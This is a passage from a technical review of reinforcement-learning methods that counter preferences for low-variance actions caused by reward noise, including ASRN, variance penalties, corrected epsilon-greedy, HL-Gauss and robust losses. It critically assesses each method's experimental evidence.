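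With the best settings for each task, STAC scored 160 on the harder ground, while the best rival scored 57. It came last of four algorithms on the easier ground and roughly tied with the others on the lander. In eight of the nine tasks, it also beat a version that used the lower of two critics' estimates, and Özalp concludes from this that pessimism about randomness generally works better. However, in three of those eight, including the lander, the best $\beta$ was 0, so the advantage there cannot have come from pessimism.

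A separate navigation task tested for risk aversion. The shortest way to the target leads through a danger zone, where each step carries up to a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 points. Özalp designed the rewards so that a risk-neutral agent should go straight through, but agents with a higher $\beta$ went around. At the centre of the zone, the expected loss is 1 point per step and its standard deviation is 3, so with a $\beta$ of 0.5 the step counts as a certain loss of 2.5 points. Özalp trained only one agent for each value of $\beta$, but the result matches the formula.

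### Deliberate penalties for variance

Some designers want steady returns for their own sake, for instance in finance or industrial control, and put the preference into the objective. Tamar and Mannor (2013), in *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms*, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \mu_{\text{risk}}\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

where the coefficient $\mu_{\text{risk}}$ sets how much expected return the agent should give up for a reduction in variance. They proved that their algorithm converges to a local optimum of this objective. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, use the same kind of objective with a coefficient $\psi$, and learn the variance from squared TD errors by the direct method of Sherstan and colleagues. Setting $\psi$ to 0 restores the ordinary objective.

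In the single-pull bandit, the right arm's score is $1 - 6.25\psi$, so the agent prefers the left arm if $\psi$ exceeds 0.16. Unlike STAC's $\beta$, this threshold depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, which lowers the threshold to 0.08.

Jain and colleagues tested their method in a grid of four rooms with a goal worth 50 points. One patch of squares gave random rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, and all other squares gave 0. Agents with the penalty learned to avoid the patch by taking another hallway. Their returns averaged about the same as those of ordinary actor-critic agents but varied much less. The ordinary agents also had critics that learned from TD errors, yet they did not avoid the patch in this way, although a detour would have lowered their average return only slightly. Very high values of $\psi$ reduced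 exploration and lowered the average return. In simulated robot tasks, the penalty reduced variance and slightly lowered the average return.

Several of these effects can act on one agent at once, so a preference for steady actions does not reveal its cause. Changing the amount of data or the coefficients helps to separate them:

| Mechanism | Favours actions with | Condition | Effect of more data |
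|---|---|---|---|
| Maximisation bias | Several noisily estimated options in the next state | The target uses the highest estimate | Disappears if step sizes shrink |
| Double Q-learning | A clearly best option in the next state | The options' estimates overlap | Disappears if step sizes shrink |
| Lower of two critics | Values on which the critics agree | The critics make different errors | Disappears if the critics converge |
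| STAC | Predictable one-step targets | $\beta$ is above 0 | Remains |
| Return-variance penalty | Steady returns | $\psi$ or $\mu_{\text{risk}}$ is above 0 | Remains |
| Sampling trap | Steady rewards | The agent explores little | Disappears only if the agent keeps trying the noisy action and step sizes shrink |

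## Adding noise to rewards, and other remedies

Vivanti and colleagues propose Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising (ASRN), which adds random noise to the steadier rewards until all rewards are about equally variable. The noise averages zero, so it doesn't change any action's mean reward.

### How the method works

ASRN begins with a measuring phase, in which the agent explores a lot and learns as usual. The program records each reward along with the size of the update it caused, $|Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}|$. At the end of this phase, it sets the noise in three steps:

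1. Sort the records by update size and divide them into bins that each hold the same number of records.
2. Compute the standard deviation $S_b$ of the rewards in each bin $b$, and find the largest, $S_{\max}$.
3. Give each bin the noise level $N_b = \sqrt{S_{\max}^2 - S_b^2}$.

For the rest of training, the program finds the bin for each new update and replaces the reward $r_t$ with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $r_t$ and standard deviation $N_b$. Variances of independent noise add, so every bin now has variance $S_{\max}^2$.

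In the coin version of the two-armed bandit, when the estimates are correct, every right pull causes an update of 2.5 times the step size, and left pulls cause none. The arms therefore fall into separate bins, with standard deviations of 2.5 for the right arm and 0 for the left. ASRN leaves the right arm's rewards unchanged and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 to the left arm's.

With normally distributed rewards, the bins separate the arms less cleanly. A right-arm reward close to its mean also causes a small update, so it lands in a low bin and receives extra noise. The top bin contains only extreme rewards. If right-arm rewards were split into ten bins, the top bin's standard deviation would be about 5, so ASRN would double the noise on the already noisy right arm.

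Wrong estimates also cause large updates, even when rewards are constant. In the endless bandit, the left arm's estimate starts at 0, and the first left pull changes it by $0.05 \times 19 = 0.95$ under the printed rule. A typical right pull changes the right arm's estimate by about 0.1, so the constant arm looks noisier at first. Vivanti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an agent whose estimates are already good enough to reflect the variance. It also needs enough exploration to cover the environment, which must not change after the measuring phase.

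Vivanti replaced update size with prediction error in 2021. Several extra networks with different random starting weights learn to predict the immediate reward. Their mean absolute error on each reward is that reward's "interest grade", and the program adds noise to the reward when its grade is below the median of recent grades. Because these networks don't predict later rewards, an inaccurate value estimate can't make a steady reward look noisy.

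However, the printed formula sets the standard deviation of the noise to the grade, not to how much less noisy the reward is than the others. Once the networks have learned that the left arm always gives a reward of 0, its grade is 0 and it receives no noise, so the method as printed would not help with the arm where agents get stuck most firmly. The 2021 results use the same bandit settings and driving comparison as the 2019 results, and they don't compare the two versions of the method.

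### The experiment on people

The idea of adding noise came from a psychology experiment. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Learning in noise*, gave people a task in which the best short-term option was the worst in the long term. Noise in the cues showing the task's current state made the best strategy much harder to find than the same amount of noise in the rewards did. Reward noise even improved performance in some situations, which Gureckis and Love attribute to more exploration.

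Vivanti and colleagues describe the task as a game called "Farming on Mars", with four levels of normally distributed reward noise. A little noise helped participants, while a lot hurt them because it hid the differences between rewards. They compare participants who stayed with the worse option to agents in the Boring Areas Trap. But the worse option gave a larger immediate reward, which is reason enough to prefer it. Unlike ASRN, the experimenters did not adapt the noise to each option's variance. More exploration therefore explains the improvement better than equal variances do.

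### Results on the bandit and in a driving simulator

On the endless bandit, most of the 100 agents with ASRN were choosing the right arm by the end, and that share was still rising slowly. Every agent without ASRN had moved permanently to the left arm. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because the update rule as printed should not make all the agents without ASRN settle on the left arm.

The second test used AirSim, a realistic driving simulator. Vivanti and colleagues trained a DQN to drive through a suburban neighbourhood using camera images, starting from weights that others had trained in a more open landscape. They compared ordinary training, ASRN, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every reward. Training lasted 2,500 games, or about nine hours. After the measuring phase ended at game 1,000, the agent with ASRN consistently drove for longer than the ordinary one,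 while the agent with noise on every reward drove for less time than the ordinary one.

They published one curve per condition and reported no repeated runs. Their paper begins by describing how much results vary between runs, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The score was also the longest drive in the last 20 games, so an agent could improve it by driving more erratically, without driving any better on average. If drive times are normally distributed with a mean of 30 seconds, the longest of 20 averages about 49 seconds when the standard deviation is 10 and 58 seconds when it is 15.

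### Longer games and more arms

In *Algorithmes de sortie du Piège de la Zone Ennuyeuse*, Noulawe Tchamanbe and Melatagia Yonta (2021) found that ASRN stops working in long games. They gave the good arm a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 7, and every other arm a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In one two-armed game of a million episodes, an agent using ASRN was stuck on the left arm from around episode 100,000 until the end.

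They proposed three versions that repeat the measuring phase at regular intervals, with five restarts in the experiments:

- **Continuous ε decay** lets exploration keep falling from its current level, but never below 1 per cent.
- **Full restart** raises exploration back to 100 per cent each time.
- **Stepwise α decay** does the same and also halves the step size at each restart.

The table gives the average percentage of correct choices in games of 500,000 and 600,000 episodes:

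| Method | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ASRN | 52 / 40 | 41 / 13 | 26 / 14 | 14 / 15 |
| Continuous ε decay | 82 / 86 | 76 / 75 | 67 / 71 | 64 / 57 |
| Full restart | 89 / 89 | 85 / 82 | 82 / 79 | 79 / 72 |
| Stepwise α decay | 96 / 97 | 96 / 93 | 90 / 91 | 91 / 82 |

In the longer games, the original method did worse than random choice for every number of arms. The exact figures are uncertain because the two-armed test used only ten agents per method. One agent stuck for a whole game lowers the average by up to ten points, so a single extra stuck agent could explain most of the fall from 52 to 40 per cent. The gap between the original and the best restarted version is much too large to explain this way.

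The original method almost stops exploring after episode 10,000. From then on, the agent leaves an arm only when that arm's estimate falls below the other arm's frozen estimate. Each switch therefore requires a lower estimate than the last, and such record lows become rarer.

If both arms were equally noisy, this would favour the right arm, because its higher mean makes record lows less likely. The agents' poor results suggest that ASRN's single measurement did not equalise the variances, which is a good reason to repeat it. But the restarts also restore exploration, and the best version also uses smaller steps. Noulawe Tchamanbe and Melatagia Yonta did not test these changes without the added noise.

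The smaller step size alone could account for much of the improvement. Without added noise, the right arm's estimate varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 5 at a step size of 0.1. Halving the step size three times reduces the standard deviation to about 1.8, so the estimate would have to fall more than five standard deviations below its mean to reach 0. A full restart also forces about 1,000 random choices, which give the agent plenty of new data on any arm it has abandoned. In a two-armed game of 500,000 episodes, the random choices from five restarts put only about 0.5 per cent of all pulls on the wrong arm.

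### What the noise repairs

Adding noise to the left arm raises its loss floor from 0 to 6.25, the same as the right arm's, and makes its value estimate fluctuate. Only the fluctuation can explain the bandit results, because nothing in those agents' training depended on the loss.

Suppose five losing tosses have lowered the right arm's estimate to −0.02 in the single-pull bandit, and the left arm's estimate is 0. Without noise, an agent that doesn't explore never returns to the right arm. With noise of standard deviation 2.5 and a step size of 0.1, any left reward below −0.2 lowers the left estimate enough to send the agent back. The chance of this happening on the first left pull is 47 per cent.

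Equalising the loss floors would matter for a program that acted on the loss. If a designer selected agents by their loss on the noised rewards, the two arms would tie, so selection would no longer favour the left one. In the softmax example that included the policy term, the derivative for the right arm's estimate would fall from 1.23 to 0 at the correct estimates. Payment by outcome also removes this incentive, without extra noise. An ordinary DQN does not compute the policy term, so equalising the floors does not change its average update.

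ASRN also adds noise only to rewards, but in longer tasks much of the loss floor can come from uncertainty about the next state's value, which ASRN leaves in place. So the driving gain, if real, could have come from extra exploration even if the loss floors stayed unequal.

The noise also slows learning. Once the left arm is as noisy as the right, an agent that samples both arms equally needs twice as many pulls to compare their average rewards with the same precision. If ASRN also doubles the right arm's noise, the agent needs about eight times the original number.

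### Exploration, smaller steps and clipping

Continued exploration and smaller steps address the sampling trap directly. When 10 per cent of pulls are random and the step size is 0.02, the agent in the single-pull bandit almost always prefers the right arm. Vivanti and colleagues object that small steps slow learning and that exploration makes the agent take actions it considers worse. Both drawbacks are real, but the random pulls lower the average reward in this example by only 0.05 per pull, and ASRN also slows learning.

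They also discuss clipping, which limits how much a single reward can change the policy. This makes bad luck less likely to drive the agent off the noisy arm, but it also makes the steady arm's estimate vary less, so an agent stuck there has more trouble leaving. Clipping the rewards themselves can remove the reason to choose the better arm. If the program limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the right arm's 3.5 and −1.5 become 1 and −1, and its mean falls from 1 to 0, the same as the left arm's.

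### Corrected epsilon-greedy

Haupt and Narayanan correct the estimates of neglected actions in two ways. Their reweighted version of epsilon-greedy divides each reward by the square root of the probability $\pi_{at'}$ with which the agent chose that action:

$$\hat\mu_a(t) = \frac{1}{N_a(t)}\sum_{t' \leq t:\; a_{t'} = a} \frac{r_{t'}}{\sqrt{\pi_{at'}}}$$

Here $N_a(t)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$. With two actions and 10 per cent exploration, the agent takes the preferred action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. A reward from the other action is therefore multiplied by 4.5, and one from the preferred action by about 1.03.

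This changes the random walk that explained the preference for safe actions. When the risky action's total reward is negative, it still changes rarely, but by larger amounts. Dividing by $\sqrt{\pi}$ multiplies the variance of each change by $1/\pi$, and the change happens with probability $\pi$, so the variance added per time step is the same whether the total is positive or negative.

Haupt and Narayanan proved that the agent then chooses each of two actions with a probability that approaches one half, under these conditions:

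- Both actions have a mean reward of 0, and one of them is riskless.
- The exploration rate is $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/2+\kappa}$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2. The theorem as printed omits the minus sign, but a later proposition includes it.

Their simulations suggest that the result also holds for some pairs of actions with other mean rewards, but not with three actions or when exploration falls as fast as $1/t$. Reweighting also doesn't give unbiased estimates of the rewards. Dividing by the full probability would, but it made the agent favour risk in their simulations.

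The second correction adds a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried:

$$\hat\mu_a(t) = \bar r_a(t) + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a(t)}}$$

where $\bar r_a(t)$ is the average reward so far. Suppose the first five right pulls all lose, so the right arm's average is −1.5, and the agent then pulls left. With $\rho = 2$, the right arm's score overtakes the left arm's after about 100 left pulls, and the agent tries the right arm again. No random pull is needed, and the left arm's rewards stay exact.

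Haupt and Narayanan proved that if $\rho$ is large enough, the agent chooses equally among all actions that share the highest mean, however many there are. The proof's only condition on the exploration rate is that it falls to zero. In simulations, the bonus worked well with $\rho = 2$ but was too weak with $\rho = 0.02$. It also keeps an agent from permanently abandoning a better action, which is the case that matters for Vivanti's claim. But it requires counting how often the agent has tried each action, which is hard when states are camera images that almost never repeat.

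### Estimating the reward first

Romoff and colleagues train a separate network to estimate the mean reward in each state, and use that estimate instead of the received reward in the critic's target. This reduces the gap between the two arms' loss floors by lowering the higher one, whereas ASRN equalises them by raising the lower one.

For Q-learning on the two arms, the program would need a separate reward estimate for each arm. Suppose the right arm's first 100 rewards average exactly 1 and the next five pulls all lose. The average reward falls only to 0.88, while an ordinary estimate with a step size of 0.1 falls to −0.02. Averaging makes the agent less likely to enter the sampling trap, but it can't help an agent that is already trapped, since the average doesn't change until the agent pulls the right arm again.

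Romoff and colleagues first tested the idea on a chain of five states with random rewards, where it gave more accurate value estimates even with large step sizes. They then added noise to the rewards in six Atari games and compared their method with the better of two versions of A2C. Without noise, it averaged 91 per cent of the better version's score. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, it averaged 524 per cent, mostly because of one game, Breakout, and the median was 195 per cent.

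These results come from three runs per setting. Some early runs failed completely because the reward network started with poor predictions, so Romoff and colleagues mixed its estimates with the received rewards during the first fifth of training. The method seems useful when rewards are noisy, but it can reduce performance when they are not.

### Training on the variance of the errors

*Learning Value Functions in Deep Policy Gradients using Residual Variance* (Flet-Berliac, Ouhamma and colleagues, 2021) presents AVEC, a method that deals with a different kind of variance from the one in Vivanti's problem. An ordinary critic minimises the mean squared error, which equals the variance of the errors plus the square of their average. AVEC minimises only the variance and then adds the average error back as a constant. The critic can therefore fit the differences between states before it gets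 the overall level right.

AVEC doesn't remove reward noise from the loss, because the right arm's variance of 6.25 stays in it no matter what the critic predicts. Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested AVEC on seven simulated robot tasks, with six runs each, and average rewards rose by 26 per cent with SAC and 39 per cent with PPO. But they assumed deterministic transitions and left random environments to future work, so these gains are not evidence of robustness to noise.

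A critic with a higher training loss can be more accurate. In two of their tasks, the ordinary PPO critic fitted its training targets better than AVEC's critic did, but AVEC's was much closer to the true values for about half of training and about as close afterwards.

### Classification instead of squared error

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) replaces the squared error with a classification loss. Its best method, HL-Gauss, divides the range of possible values into bins and turns each target into a bell-shaped histogram centred on it, usually spread over about six bins. The network learns to predict these histograms by minimising cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and its value estimate is the mean of the predicted histogram.

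For the right arm, the best prediction is a histogram with one peak at 3.5 and another at −1.5, which still has a mean of 1. The right arm's loss floor is still higher than the left arm's, but by much less than before. If the peaks don't overlap, uncertainty about which of the two equally likely peaks will occur adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the floor, compared with 6.25 under squared error. Doubling all rewards would quadruple the squared-error gap but leave the histogram gap at 0.69.

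Farebrother and colleagues tested HL-Gauss with two kinds of randomness. In one test, they trained agents on recorded Atari games and added random amounts between 0 and $\eta$ to the rewards. Performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error as $\eta$ increased from 0.1 to 1. However, this noise has a mean of $\eta/2$, so it also changes the task by rewarding the agent for each extra step it survives.

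The other, cleaner test uses "sticky actions", a common feature of Atari experiments that repeats the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent instead of carrying out the new one. HL-Gauss beat squared error across 60 games with sticky actions, but the two performed about equally well without them. The advantage therefore seems to depend on randomness, and Farebrother and colleagues attribute it partly to less overfitting to noisy targets. HL-Gauss would not by itself free an agent from the sampling trap, because better fitting does not provide data on actions the agent no longer tries.

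### Updates that limit large errors

Another approach is to reduce the effect of large TD errors, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. A common choice is the smooth L1 loss, which acts like squared error for small errors but limits the influence of large ones. This can create the very preference for steady actions that Vivanti feared. Suppose an arm pays 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its mean is 1. If the loss treats any error above 1 as if it were 1, the estimate settles where the upward and downward updates balance:

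$$0.1 \times 1 = 0.9 \times q, \qquad q \approx 0.11$$

The agent would then choose a sure reward of 0.5 over an arm with a mean reward of 1, even with unlimited data. Whether it undervalues or overvalues an arm depends on the shape of the reward distribution. If the arm instead gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1, its mean is still 1, but the estimate settles at 1.89.

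*Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (Kobayashi, 2026) derives two other ways to limit updates. Both use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens at high and low inputs. One multiplies the TD error by a positive factor that depends only on the current estimate. This acts like a change in step size, so the average update is still zero when the estimate equals the mean target. The other transforms the target and the estimate separately and uses the difference between the results. This limits the effect of extreme targets, but the estimate can settle away from the mean, as with the smooth L1 loss.

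Kobayashi's full algorithm, PQAC, combines the two and uses several sigmoids spread over the range of values. In tests with 28 training runs per method, the first rule did better on a simulated running task and the second did better on an object-pushing task. PQAC was robust on both. These results pool runs with noisy rewards and runs with less reliable value estimates, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from handling reward noise.

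In a further test, the agent earned more reward the more closely its actions matched random samples from an expert's policy. PQAC outperformed ordinary actor-critic training, but the performance of both dropped by about the same amount when the expert was poorly trained. Kobayashi also warns that ignoring some of the data could slow learning in large environments, and suggests combining the method with active exploration.
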